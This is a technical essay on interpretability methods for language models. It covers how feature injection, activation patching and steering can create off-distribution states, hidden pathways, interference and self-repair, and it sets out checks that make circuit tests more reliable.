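A successful injection at the newline doesn't show that the model ordinarily relies on that position. It helps to check first whether the injected feature is active there on its source prompt. In Gemma 2 9B, the feature for words that rhyme with "night" also fires on the newline after the first line of a couplet with that rhyme, but not after the second line, when there is no rhyme left to plan. Maar and colleagues found a similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B that fires on the rhyming words but not on the newline, which is consistent with the failure of newline steering in Llama.

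Activation patching is closer to normal operation than injection, because it inserts a state that the model computed on a real prompt. In Gemma 3 27B, Ma and Rui also tried steering at the newline, which produced the new rhyme in 85 to 95 per cent of cases at the best layers, compared with a peak of 63 per cent for patching. The prompts differed, so the figures are not directly comparable. Steering also used an amplified difference, so it may have overstated the newline's usual influence. Patching still inserts something from outside, and Ma and Rui acknowledge that the newline might affect the rhyme only when a researcher has put new information there.

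The most direct check is to change only features that the model activated itself. Lindsey and colleagues did this when they suppressed the active "rabbit" features at the newline, and the model ended the line with "habit" instead. This is better evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku was using a plan in that poem than the "green" injection is. The suppression pushed the features below zero, so the test would be worth repeating with the features set exactly to zero.

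Maar and colleagues ran a different removal test on Gemma 3 27B by preventing later tokens from attending to particular positions. The model could still rhyme and plan well when they blocked only the newline or only the last word of the first line, but it could no longer rhyme properly when they blocked both. Either token can therefore supply the rhyme if the other is unavailable, and a researcher who removed only one might wrongly conclude that it plays no part. The second line also led to its rhyme most reliably when neither was blocked, which suggests that the model normally uses both.

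## Activation states the model does not reach on its own

Unlike activation patching, injecting a feature usually creates an off-distribution state, meaning a pattern of activations that no natural input produces. The model's later layers were trained on activations from real text. They still compute an output from the injected state, but they may do so through a mechanism that the model doesn't use on real text. The injection could then produce the predicted answer without showing anything about how the model normally works.

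### Extreme values and unfamiliar combinations

An injection can leave the natural distribution because a single value is too large. A "California" feature that never exceeds 12 on ordinary text is out of range at 30. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that Lindsey and colleagues multiply some feature activations by up to 15. Inhibition can also produce values outside the natural range, because researchers often clamp features to negative multiples of their values, while JumpReLU never gives a feature a negative activation.

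A large injection also weakens signals that the researcher didn't touch. Before each layer reads the residual stream, the model rescales it to a roughly constant size, so adding a long vector shrinks everything else in the stream. Suppose the stream has length 100 and the injected vector is at right angles to it. A vector of length 30 shrinks the other signals by about 4 per cent, and one of length 100 shrinks them by 29 per cent. The local replacement model keeps the scaling from the original run, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is why it predicts the size of a perturbation's effects poorly.

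An injection can also combine ordinary activation values that never occur together. If a researcher injects "California" at its natural strength at the word "Dallas", the "Dallas" features are still active, and probably no ordinary text produces this combination at one token. Freezing attention adds another mismatch, because the attention weights come from a sentence about Texas.

Grant and colleagues prove that such combinations are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids the problem, because any value of one coordinate can occur with any value of the others. Features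 are far less independent than that. A sentence about Oakland activates "California" along with many related features, whereas an injection supplies only the features the researcher picked.

Grant and colleagues also measured three common techniques in large language models, and all three moved activations away from the natural distribution. One technique only passed activations through a sparse autoencoder, without changing any feature. The injection formula avoids this source of divergence. Researchers still need to know which divergences are harmful, because few experiments of this kind would remain if any divergence disqualified them.

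### Divergence that later computation ignores

Some changes have no effect on what follows. If the next step multiplies the activations h by a matrix W, and the added vector v satisfies Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

and the result is the same however long v is. Grant and colleagues extend the idea from one matrix to the whole of the remaining computation. They also give an example in which later layers use only the sign of a quantity. Raising that quantity from 2 to 200 would then do nothing, even if 200 never occurs naturally. A state can therefore be far from anything natural and still be harmless.

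Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. If a researcher claims only that a feature can control the answer, it doesn't matter which pathway the injection uses. But researchers testing circuits nearly always claim that the model normally uses the feature, for example to get from a state to its capital. An injection that works through a pathway that is inactive on natural text would undermine that claim. These researchers also make claims about intermediate features, which an injection can disturb even when the final answer stays the same.

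A successful injection remains suspect despite this argument. If the answer changed, later layers evidently responded to at least part of what the researcher added, but we don't yet know which part.

### The right answer through the wrong unit

Grant and colleagues illustrate a hidden pathway, one that is silent on natural inputs, with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and passes them to three units:

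unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network adds up the three units and assigns the input to class A if the total is positive. There are two natural inputs of class A and two of class B.

To turn B into A, a researcher might add the average class-A input minus the average class-B input, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This is a common way to build a steering vector.

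| Input | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, plus the difference | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, plus the difference | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

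Both altered inputs now count as class A, so a researcher who looked only at the total would record two successes. But the first input's total comes entirely from unit 3, which is off for every natural input. Unit 3 turns on because the vector subtracts 0.5 from h₄, which was already zero, leaving it at an out-of-range value of −0.5. If h₄ had stayed at zero, the total would have been zero too. A researcher makes the same mistake by "inhibiting" a feature that is already inactive, as happened in Jacopin's rhyme experiments.

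The second altered input turns on unit 1, as a natural class-A input does, but through a combination of values that does not occur on natural inputs. Each of the four values is within its usual range. However, h₁ and h₂ only bring unit 1 up to its threshold, and the remaining 0.25 comes from h₄, which on natural inputs is positive only in class B.

One proposed safeguard moves the altered activations to the nearest point among the natural class-A inputs and their mixtures. This turns both altered inputs into (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), for which the total is zero. Grant and colleagues conclude that the divergence caused the original effect. They are right about unit 3, but the safeguard is very strict. The point (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) is the average of the two class-A inputs, yet the network doesn't assign it to class A. Since the network may not process an average of natural states as it does the natural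 states themselves, an effect that disappears under this correction did not necessarily come from a hidden pathway.

### Changes that show only in other contexts

A divergence may also have consequences that the tested prompt doesn't reveal. To show this, Grant and colleagues add a final layer to the same network, with a number c that represents the context. The network now picks the largest of three scores, with ties going to the earlier letter:

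A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3

B = 0.25

C = unit 3 + c − 1

For the first altered input, unit 3 is 0.5, so A and B are both 0.25 and C is c − 0.5. In a context where c is 0.5, C is zero and the network answers A, as the researcher intended. If c is 0.9, C is 0.4 and the network answers C. None of the natural inputs would give that answer at c = 0.9, because C would be −0.1. Grant and colleagues say the problem appears for c between 0.75 and 1, though by their numbers the range extends to 1.25.

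An injection that has only the expected effect on the Dallas sentence could still have unrelated effects in a longer passage or a different kind of question. Researchers can't test every context, so they can't rule this out.

### An earlier dispute about dormant directions

The worry about hidden pathways goes back at least to Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They studied a form of patching that replaces the activations along one direction only:

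h_new = h_target + (p_source − p_target) × v

where v is a direction of length 1, and p_source and p_target measure how far the two prompts' activations extend along it. Researchers often find v by training it to change the answer. Makelov and colleagues argued that training can produce a mixture of two unsuitable directions. One differs between the prompts but has no influence on the output, so they call it disconnected. The other could influence the output but doesn't differ between the prompts, so they call it dormant. In the mixture, the difference along the disconnected direction switches on the dormant one.

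Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The second unit is zero for every input, so the output normally comes from the third alone. Patching along an equal mixture of the first two units, from an input of 5 into an input of 1, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the network had received a 5, although the third unit still holds 1.

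Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave something away, and it has to name Mary as the recipient. They trained a direction in an MLP layer that earlier researchers had found unimportant for this task. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. Patching the layer's entire activation increased the preference by 8 per cent.

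Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object mainly that removing the ignored part is a test that rejects good explanations as well as bad ones. The third unit of the copying network does carry the signal, yet the test leaves only 20 per cent of its effect, so the output in the example would be 1.8 instead of 5. They also note that the GPT-2 direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A measure based on preferences can mislead here. If the probability of the correct name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference would drop by about half while the answer stayed the same. They also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, because it trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and such a direction can learn merely to return one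 answer. They regard such cases as discoveries about how networks distribute information and consider "illusion" the wrong word.

Makelov and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argue that several components often share a task, so a component that consistently shifts the preference by half matters even if it can't change the answer alone. They also acknowledge that the labels in the copying network depend on the choice of axes, and that rotating the axes can make the "illusory" direction the faithful one.

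Wu and colleagues are right that removing the ignored part is not a reliable test by itself, but their objection doesn't explain the result of the full-layer patch. The effect vanished when the layer received a state it had computed on the other prompt, which suggests that the trained direction worked by creating an artificial mixture.

Injecting a transcoder feature avoids this problem. The researcher sets the amount directly instead of reading it from a direction that may be disconnected, and writes to the MLP's output instead of its hidden neurons. Makelov and colleagues also found the residual stream less vulnerable. A direction trained in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7 per cent, enough to reverse it on average, and by 127.5 per cent after a comparable removal. Like the dormant direction, though, an absent feature can influence the output but is off on the prompt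 under study. This is less worrying because the feature is active on its source prompt, where the model presumably uses it.

### Planting hidden pathways on purpose

The dispute was hard to settle because nobody knows which successes in a real model used the normal mechanism. In September 2026, Liu and Chen avoided this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by building their own hidden pathways into pretrained models. They used GPT-2 small, two Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and "he" or "she" after the opening of a sentence about someone such as a king or a queen.

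Each planted unit computes

a = ReLU(u · x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP layer and u is a direction. The threshold b is slightly higher than the largest value of u · x on any of the test prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of them and the model's answers stay the same, but an intervention that pushes x far enough along u turns it on. Half of the directions are ones along which natural activity varies a lot, so an intervention can reach them by overshooting. The rest are directions in which natural activity hardly varies.

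The pathways came in four versions. One used new units that wrote directly to the output. Two others drove existing neurons, either one or 64, beyond their usual range. The hardest version spread the signal over 128 existing neurons and kept each within its natural range, so only their combination was unnatural.

Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations of model, task and pathway, and compared the outcomes with the pathways on and off. They counted an intervention as a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the intended answer with the pathways on but not with them off.

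### Distance from natural activations fails as a warning

One way to catch these cases is to measure how far the altered activations are from natural ones. Liu and Chen scored several such measures by how often they placed a success produced by the wrong mechanism farther from natural activations than a genuine success. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

Two measures, distance to the nearest natural activation and distance from the local pattern of natural activations, scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the gender task in every model. Neither measure exceeded 0.62 on any task. Scores below 0.5 mean that the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can be enough for a planted pathway to alter the decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

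The same measures did better, at 0.53 to 0.84, when Liu and Chen included failed interventions and tried to identify where the pathways had supplied most of the decision. So distance is related to the use of hidden pathways in general, but it doesn't help identify that use in successful interventions, which are the ones researchers interpret.

Grant and colleagues proposed a more elaborate test that isolates the unusual part of the altered state, adds it to natural examples and checks whether the model's outputs change. Its scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87, depending on the model, task and pathway.

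### Clamping later activity to its natural range

Liu and Chen had more success with a test of what happens after the intervention. They first recorded the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1 per cent at each end. They then repeated the intervention and clamped every neuron to its range, layer by layer. The score is

(lead before clamping − lead after clamping) / typical natural lead

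where the lead is the chosen answer's advantage over the alternative in logits. A negative result counts as zero. A high score means that the decision depended on activity outside the natural range.

This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 at identifying wrong-mechanism successes when the pathway pushed individual units out of range. Liu and Chen treat these figures as a sanity check, because clamping a planted unit to its natural value of zero is almost the same as removing it. When every neuron stayed in range, the test was much less reliable. They tried to improve it by first moving each layer's activity to the local pattern formed by its 30 nearest natural examples:

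| Pathways with every neuron in range | Clamping only | Local correction, then clamping |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, gender | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small, verbs | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, verbs | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, verbs | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verbs | 0.63 | 0.85 |

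The correction helped in the three larger models, but Qwen's result on the gender task was still no better than chance. Small differences in the table mean little, because some scores changed by up to 0.21 when Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware.

Liu and Chen also found that directions trained to change the answer tend to work through hidden pathways. When the planted pathways drove units out of range and were present during training, they supplied most of the decision in 81 to 100 per cent of the successes on the gender task. Their test of directions trained on the original models, then applied at up to four times the normal size, is more relevant to injection. This training could not have exploited the planted pathways, yet the same kinds of pathway supplied most of the decision in 31 to 77 per cent of the successes on the gender task, though only 2 to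 24 per cent on the verb task. Overshooting alone can thus be enough to activate a hidden pathway if the enlarged direction reaches one.

### How often it happens in unmodified models

Liu and Chen also ran the clamping test on the original models, because planted pathways show what can go wrong but not how often it does. They counted the successes in which out-of-range activity supplied more than a typical natural lead. For standard interventions, the figure was at most 0.8 per cent in any model and task. It was zero for patches of the full state and at most 0.2 per cent for mean-difference vectors, even though some of these vectors were up to five times their natural size. This is the best evidence that hidden pathways are not a routine problem.

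The test would probably have caught wrong-mechanism successes in the unmodified models if single units had left their range. In the models with planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80 to 94 per cent of such cases, but at most 2.6 per cent of those where only the combination of unit values was unnatural. We can therefore infer almost nothing about unnatural combinations from the low figure for unmodified models.

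Liu and Chen also trained directions that had to avoid both the direction the model normally uses and the site's main directions of variation. In Qwen2.5-7B, when they excluded a single main direction, 49 of the 154 successes on the verb task depended on out-of-range activity, in neurons that are normally active but were driven beyond their usual values. There is no way to confirm that these successes used the wrong mechanism, because clamping can itself cause later layers to compensate. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes of the same kind depended on out-of-range activity. The risk of relying on such activity seems to rise when an intervention has to avoid the direction the model normally uses, though not in every model.

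### What carries over to injected features

The 0.8 per cent figure comes from choices between two answers, with prompts that differed in one variable and strengths of up to about five. It is not an estimate for injection experiments, because neither study injected transcoder features into a prompt. The synonym swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku began to work within that range of strengths, but the capital swap in Gemma used ten times the natural strength. Both swaps also changed whole groups of features at once, which creates more opportunities for unnatural combinations.

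Injection should also be safer than the trained directions because a dictionary's features are learned by reconstructing natural activity, not by training them to produce a particular answer. However, researchers partly reintroduce selection for an answer when they try many features, layer ranges and strengths and keep whatever produces the predicted one. This search is far weaker than training a direction, but it also favours any setting that produces the answer, even through a hidden pathway. Such pathways could come from weights between features that never fire together on real text.

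Ameisen and colleagues train the transcoder only on activations from the original model, so its readings are less reliable when an injection has altered the residual stream. A pathway that was inactive throughout the transcoder's training probably has no feature of its own, so the downstream features could look normal while something else produces the answer. To reduce this risk, a researcher should examine the MLP neurons as well as the features, along with the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reconstruct.

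Liu and Chen's test covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it would miss a hidden pathway through attention or at an earlier position. If a researcher injects a planned rhyme at a line break and lets the model write the whole line, the test has to cover every later token.

### Checks for an injection experiment

For the capital swap, the researcher first collects prompts that the model completes with "Sacramento" without any intervention. The prompts should vary in wording, because a single template would make the natural ranges too narrow. Estimating the most extreme 0.1 per cent takes thousands of prompts, so using each neuron's minimum and maximum is simpler with a smaller collection. The researcher then runs the injection and lists the neurons and features that leave their ranges. Some will probably do so harmlessly, so the list identifies what to investigate but doesn't by itself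 show that the result is invalid.

Next, the researcher repeats the injection with those neurons clamped to their ranges. Under constrained patching, the clamps should go after the last patched layer. Suppose "Sacramento" typically leads "Austin" by 5 logits on natural prompts and by 4 after the injection. If clamping reduces the lead to 3, the score is (4 − 3)/5 = 0.2, and most of the effect came from activity within the normal range. If clamping instead puts "Austin" ahead by 2, the score is (4 + 2)/5 = 1.2, and the answer depended on out-of-range activity.

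Applying the same clamps to the Oakland prompt helps because the model should still answer "Sacramento" there. If it doesn't, the clamps themselves are doing damage. If the score on the Dallas prompt is high, it is also worth repeating the test with the injection strength just above the onset, because the strong injection may have driven the right neurons too hard. A result that survives clamping at the lower strength is much more convincing. A low score still leaves unnatural combinations untested. The local correction can detect some of them, but, as in the small network, it can also remove effects that didn't come from a silent unit.

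As a last check, the researcher can vary the context by replacing Dallas with Houston, turning the sentence into a question, placing it inside a longer passage, and letting the model write several more sentences. Grant and colleagues recommend testing sensitivity to context and reporting any divergence that affects later computation. The researcher should record every answer, not only whether it matches the prediction. For example, the hidden pathway in the small network eventually produced class C, which was neither the original answer nor the intended one.

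## Interference with the features already active

At each token, an injected feature shares the residual stream with every feature the prompt has already activated. Interference is any unintended interaction between the injected feature and these. It can make a correct circuit hypothesis fail its test or an incorrect one pass.

### Competition with the original evidence

A downstream feature sums its inputs. Injecting "California" adds support for "Sacramento", but the "Texas" features still support "Austin". Active features can also directly lower the score of a rival answer. In the graph for Michael Jordan's sport, Ameisen and colleagues found that features related to basketball have positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football". Injecting features for a football player into that prompt would have to overcome both effects.

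A swap removes much of this competition, which is why it often works where injection alone fails. Suppose "Austin" leads "Sacramento" by 8 logits, injecting "California" narrows the gap by 6, and inhibiting "Texas" narrows it by 3:

| Run | Lead of "Sacramento" over "Austin" |
|---|---|
| neither change | −8 |
| injection only | −2 |
| inhibition only | −5 |
| both | +1 |

Only the run with both changes puts "Sacramento" ahead. A researcher who ran only the first and last rows would know that the two changes together accounted for 9 logits, but not whether the injection contributed all 9 or almost none. Finding out requires all four runs, which take little compute.

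The inhibition-only run shows how much the original answer depends on "Texas". It may also produce a third answer, as when Lin suppressed "Texas" and the model named Albany, so the researcher should record the scores of several candidates. The injection-only run shows whether "California" can determine the answer while the original evidence is intact. This is a harder test, but it needs a stronger injection (a third stronger in this example), which takes the model further from its natural state. Inhibiting "Texas" to exactly zero allows a weaker injection without pushing any feature below its natural minimum.

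### Testing whether the two effects add up

The four runs also show whether the injection's effect depends on the inhibition. The interaction between them is

I = Y_both − Y_inject − Y_inhibit + Y_neither

where Y is the lead in logits. In the table, I = 1 + 2 + 5 − 8 = 0, so the effects simply add. If the lead with both changes had been +5, the interaction would have been 4. It is important to calculate this from logits. The answer changes only in the fourth run, which looks like an interaction even though there is none.

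Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* to study how attention heads depend on the rest of a model. In GPT-2 small, they examined a head that helps name the person who received something. Inserting the head's usual output into a run on an altered prompt raised the correct name's lead by 2.58 logits. Replacing that output in a normal run, where the rest of the circuit was active, lowered the lead by only 0.29. The head's measured effect varied almost ninefold with the state of the other components. The study tested heads rather than injected features, but a feature's effect on its source prompt may be a similarly poor guide to its effect on the target prompt.

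Matched prompts should reduce the problem. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small in two ways, by inserting each head's output and by replacing it. The two rankings correlated at 0.92 when the prompts differed only by swapped names. The correlation fell to 0.51 when the altered prompt used three different names, with none repeated.

Some circuits are expected to produce interactions between injected and active features, so not every interaction is interference. For example, "California" should raise "say Sacramento" much more when "say a capital" is also active. Lindsey and colleagues describe a similar dependence in arithmetic. Given (4 + 5) * 3, Claude 3.5 Haiku activates "4 + 5" features that by default push it to answer 9. When other features indicate more steps, the same features also feed a calculation that uses 9 as an intermediate result. Injecting them into different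 expressions could therefore have different effects without any interference. Researchers should state the expected interaction in advance and count only departures from it as interference.

### Connections that natural text never uses

Interference can also come from connections that play no part in normal processing. The virtual weight from a source feature s to a later target t is

V_(s→t) = ⟨ Σ W_dec^(s,ℓ), W_enc^t ⟩, summed over layers ℓ_s ≤ ℓ < ℓ_t

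Here W_dec^(s,ℓ) is the vector that s writes to layer ℓ, W_enc^t is the pattern that t responds to, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. The weight measures how closely the vectors that s writes before t's layer match t's pattern. It covers the direct route through the residual stream at one token and leaves out attention.

Because so many features share the stream, nearly every pair has some weight between them. Ameisen and colleagues checked how many of these weights matter in their 18-layer model. They calculated the weights of all the connections of 1,000 features involved in addition, then looked at which connected pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of text. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share connected features that were never active together.

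They regard this as suggestive rather than conclusive, because the sample may have missed the rare texts that use a connection. A strong negative weight can also matter even if its two features never fire together, because the weight itself may prevent them from doing so. For example, if "California" suppresses "Texas" in this way, injecting "California" would also inhibit "Texas", and the injection-only run would no longer test the injection alone. Measuring the "Texas" features in that run would reveal this.

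An injection can put an unused positive weight to work for the first time. Suppose "California" has a weight of 0.4 to an unrelated feature with a threshold of 1. Its natural activation is 3, so it normally contributes 1.2:

| Run | Input from other features | Input from "California" | Total | Unrelated feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland prompt | −2 | 1.2 | −0.8 | off |
| Dallas prompt | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | off |
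| Dallas prompt, injection at 1× | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 | on |
| Dallas prompt, injection at 10× | 0.5 | 12 | 12.5 | on |

Other features keep the unrelated feature off on the Oakland prompt but not on the Dallas prompt, where even an injection at natural strength turns it on. An injection at 10× turns it on in either context.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer and found a clear example of a harmful connection. The token "IN" has its largest direct weight to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The connection makes the model's predictions worse whenever it affects them, but it rarely has much effect because other signals outweigh it. For instance, when the model completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", it adds up contributions from the current token, attention and the MLP. Each contribution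 is largest for a different wrong token, but the model predicts "E" because all three contribute fairly strongly to it.

A strong injection upsets this kind of balance because multiplying a feature's activation by ten also multiplies its stray effects by ten, while the signals that normally outweigh them stay the same. When Turner and colleagues removed the 70 per cent of connections with the least effect on the model's output, its loss, the measure of prediction error, rose by only 0.01 nats. But they measured this on ordinary text, so the same connections could matter more during an injection.

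Attribution graphs offer little protection against this interference, although Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding interference weights was Anthropic's main motivation for studying them. The Dallas graph leaves out "California", and the Oakland graph shows only the effects of "California" on the features active there, so neither includes the new connection in the table.

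To identify suspicious connections, a researcher can weight each one by how often it is used on natural text. The version that Ameisen and colleagues propose is

V_(s→t) × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

where E is the average over the text and a_s and a_t are the two activations. If the features never fire together, the result is zero. For a feature that makes the 18-layer model name a game, many of the largest raw weights led to features with no obvious relation to games, and this correction removed many of them. The measure handles inhibition badly and depends heavily on how often features coincide. It is therefore better for deciding which downstream features to watch than for ruling out an effect.

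### Normalisation weakens the other signals

Rescaling, which shrinks every other signal when the injected vector is long, can also weaken the signals that oppose a stray effect. Suppose a later neuron turns on when a "capital" signal contributes at least 4.5. The researcher injects a vector of length 60 at right angles to a stream of length 100:

before: contribution = 5.0, so the neuron is on

after: contribution = 5.0 × 100/√(100² + 60²) ≈ 4.3, so the neuron is off

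The injected "California" vector has no connection to the "capital" signal, but it has turned off a neuron that depends on that signal. A researcher might wrongly conclude that "California" inhibits "capital". A real inhibitory connection would affect particular features, whereas rescaling shrinks every existing signal by the same 14 per cent. Comparing several unrelated signals can therefore distinguish the two.

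The final rescaling before the output also brings the logits closer together. In this example it would reduce an 8-logit lead for "Austin" to about 6.9 without adding any support for "Sacramento". A slightly smaller lead is therefore weak evidence for a circuit. But this rescaling cannot reverse the order of the two answers, so a changed answer needs another explanation.

Removing a component has the opposite effect, since a shorter stream makes the remaining signals relatively larger. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30 per cent of an attention head's direct effect on average. The figure is rough because the measurements were noisy and they had to cap each one between 0 and 100 per cent. In a swap, the effects of the inhibition and the injection on the stream's length may partly cancel, but not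 reliably when the multiples are −4 and 10.

### Components that compensate

Other parts of the model can also counteract an intervention. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that ablating one attention layer often led another to compensate, and that late MLP layers lower the score of the most likely token. Researchers call such compensation self-repair. If previously inactive features dampen an injection in the same way, a correct circuit will appear weaker than it is.

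In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, challenged the idea that compensating components are waiting in reserve. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried between 53 and 57 per cent of the preference for the correct verdict. They varied the activation of these neurons in steps and measured how much each of 81 downstream units contributed to the verdict. The result fitted a straight line,

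E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is 1 at the neurons' normal activation and −1 at their activation on a matching statement with the opposite truth value. The term "own" is the part of the unit's contribution that doesn't depend on those neurons, and γ is the slope. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units and negative for 52. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight, because it pushes against the signal in proportion to the signal's strength.

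Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths with a median error of 9 per cent of each unit's range. This suggests that counterweights already act in the normal run and that ablation only removes their opposition. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation Ahmad and colleagues examined, much less than in Rushing and Nanda's study, though Ahmad and colleagues replaced activations instead of removing them. The evidence comes from one task and units chosen for their connection to words about truth, so the share of counterweights could differ elsewhere. The response also levelled off beyond λ = −1, so the fitted lines cannot be relied on to predict the effects of injections at ten times the natural strength.

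Both kinds of compensation may exist. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined "backup" heads, which earlier research had identified as substitutes for the main heads. One backup head had an effect of 0.05 logits normally and 0.31 after the researchers ablated the main heads. Three others that closely resemble the main heads had about the same effect with or without the ablation.

This distinction helps explain why injections need high strengths. A counterweight that responds directly to "California" also opposes it on the Oakland prompt, where the model still answers "Sacramento" at natural strength, so it can't fully explain why the Dallas prompt needs 10×. A component that turns on only when "California" is active alongside the features of the Dallas prompt could explain it. To test for one, a researcher can list the features that are inactive on both natural prompts but active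 after the injection, clamp them to zero and repeat the strength series. If a weaker injection now changes the answer, those features were dampening its effect.

Partial inhibition can also mislead. In the models with two main neurons, changing both moved the counterweights more than changing either one alone. At low doses, the combined effect was larger than the sum of the two separate effects. Ahmad and colleagues explain that when they changed only one neuron, the other still carried the signal. Similarly, if only half of the "Texas" features are inhibited, the other half may still support "Austin", so the inhibition-only run should cover the whole supernode.

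### Predicting side effects before the injection

Some features cause more interference than others, and researchers may be able to predict which ones. Duan tested this in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (June 2026), using 300 sparse autoencoder features in each of four models. Duan added each feature's decoder vector once at the last token of various texts, including texts where the feature was inactive.

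Duan measured two properties of the result. Stability is the average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between the change in the logits on each text and the average change over all texts. It is high if the feature has a similar effect across texts. Collateral spread is the number of monitored downstream features whose activation changes by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the effect on the logits. A low value means the feature changes the output without changing many other features.

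The predictors came from four kinds of information available without any intervention:

- the geometry of the feature's vectors, including how crowded its decoder vector is by those of other features
- how often and how strongly the feature activates
- which other features are active with it
- how large its direct effect on the output would be

A vector that overlaps with many others is likely to affect any component that reads them. This overlap, or crowding, was the best single predictor of how many downstream features changed in GPT-2 small, with a correlation of 0.47. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best single predictor was the size of the direct effect on the output, with a correlation of 0.46.

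A combined model that excluded activation strength predicted the number of changed features with correlations from 0.38 in Gemma-2 2B to 0.63 in Llama. Averaged over eight measures of side effects, its correlations exceeded those from activation frequency alone by 0.19 in Gemma, 0.39 in GPT-2, 0.42 in Pythia-70M and 0.45 in Llama.

Duan then used the predictions to pick features expected to be clean or messy and tested both groups on new texts:

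| Model | Stability, clean vs messy | Collateral spread, clean vs messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 vs 0.538 | 3.49 vs 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 vs 0.803 | 0.68 vs 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.174 vs 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 vs 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 vs 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 vs 0.281 |

In Llama, the features predicted to be clean had about a quarter less collateral spread, which is a large enough difference to be useful, but in Gemma they had only 4 per cent less. Each group had between 25 and 32 features, and the additions were probably much weaker than a typical injection. In GPT-2, the advantage in collateral spread faded when Duan doubled the strength. For a circuit test, the predictions are most useful for choosing between features that fit the hypothesis equally well, because picking the cleanest feature overall could leave out the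 one the circuit uses.

### Measuring the interference that remains

After the injection, the researcher should record every feature that changes, including those outside the proposed circuit. Some unexpected changes will be harmless consequences of the injected concept. If injecting the "California" feature activates a feature for Los Angeles that is also active on the Oakland prompt, the injection is probably reproducing normal processing. Interference is more likely if the injection activates features that are active on neither natural prompt, or weakens features of the Dallas prompt that the circuit predicts will not change.

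The number of such changes is hard to interpret without a comparison. Suppose "California" causes 60 of them. If unrelated features injected at the same token, in the same layers and with vectors of the same length cause between 50 and 70, most of the 60 probably result from disturbing the residual stream in general. If they cause about 10, "California" interacts with this prompt in some more specific way, and its virtual weights are the first thing to check for an explanation. The unrelated features should have about as many close neighbours among the decoder vectors as "California" does, because a feature with few would probably cause fewer changes.

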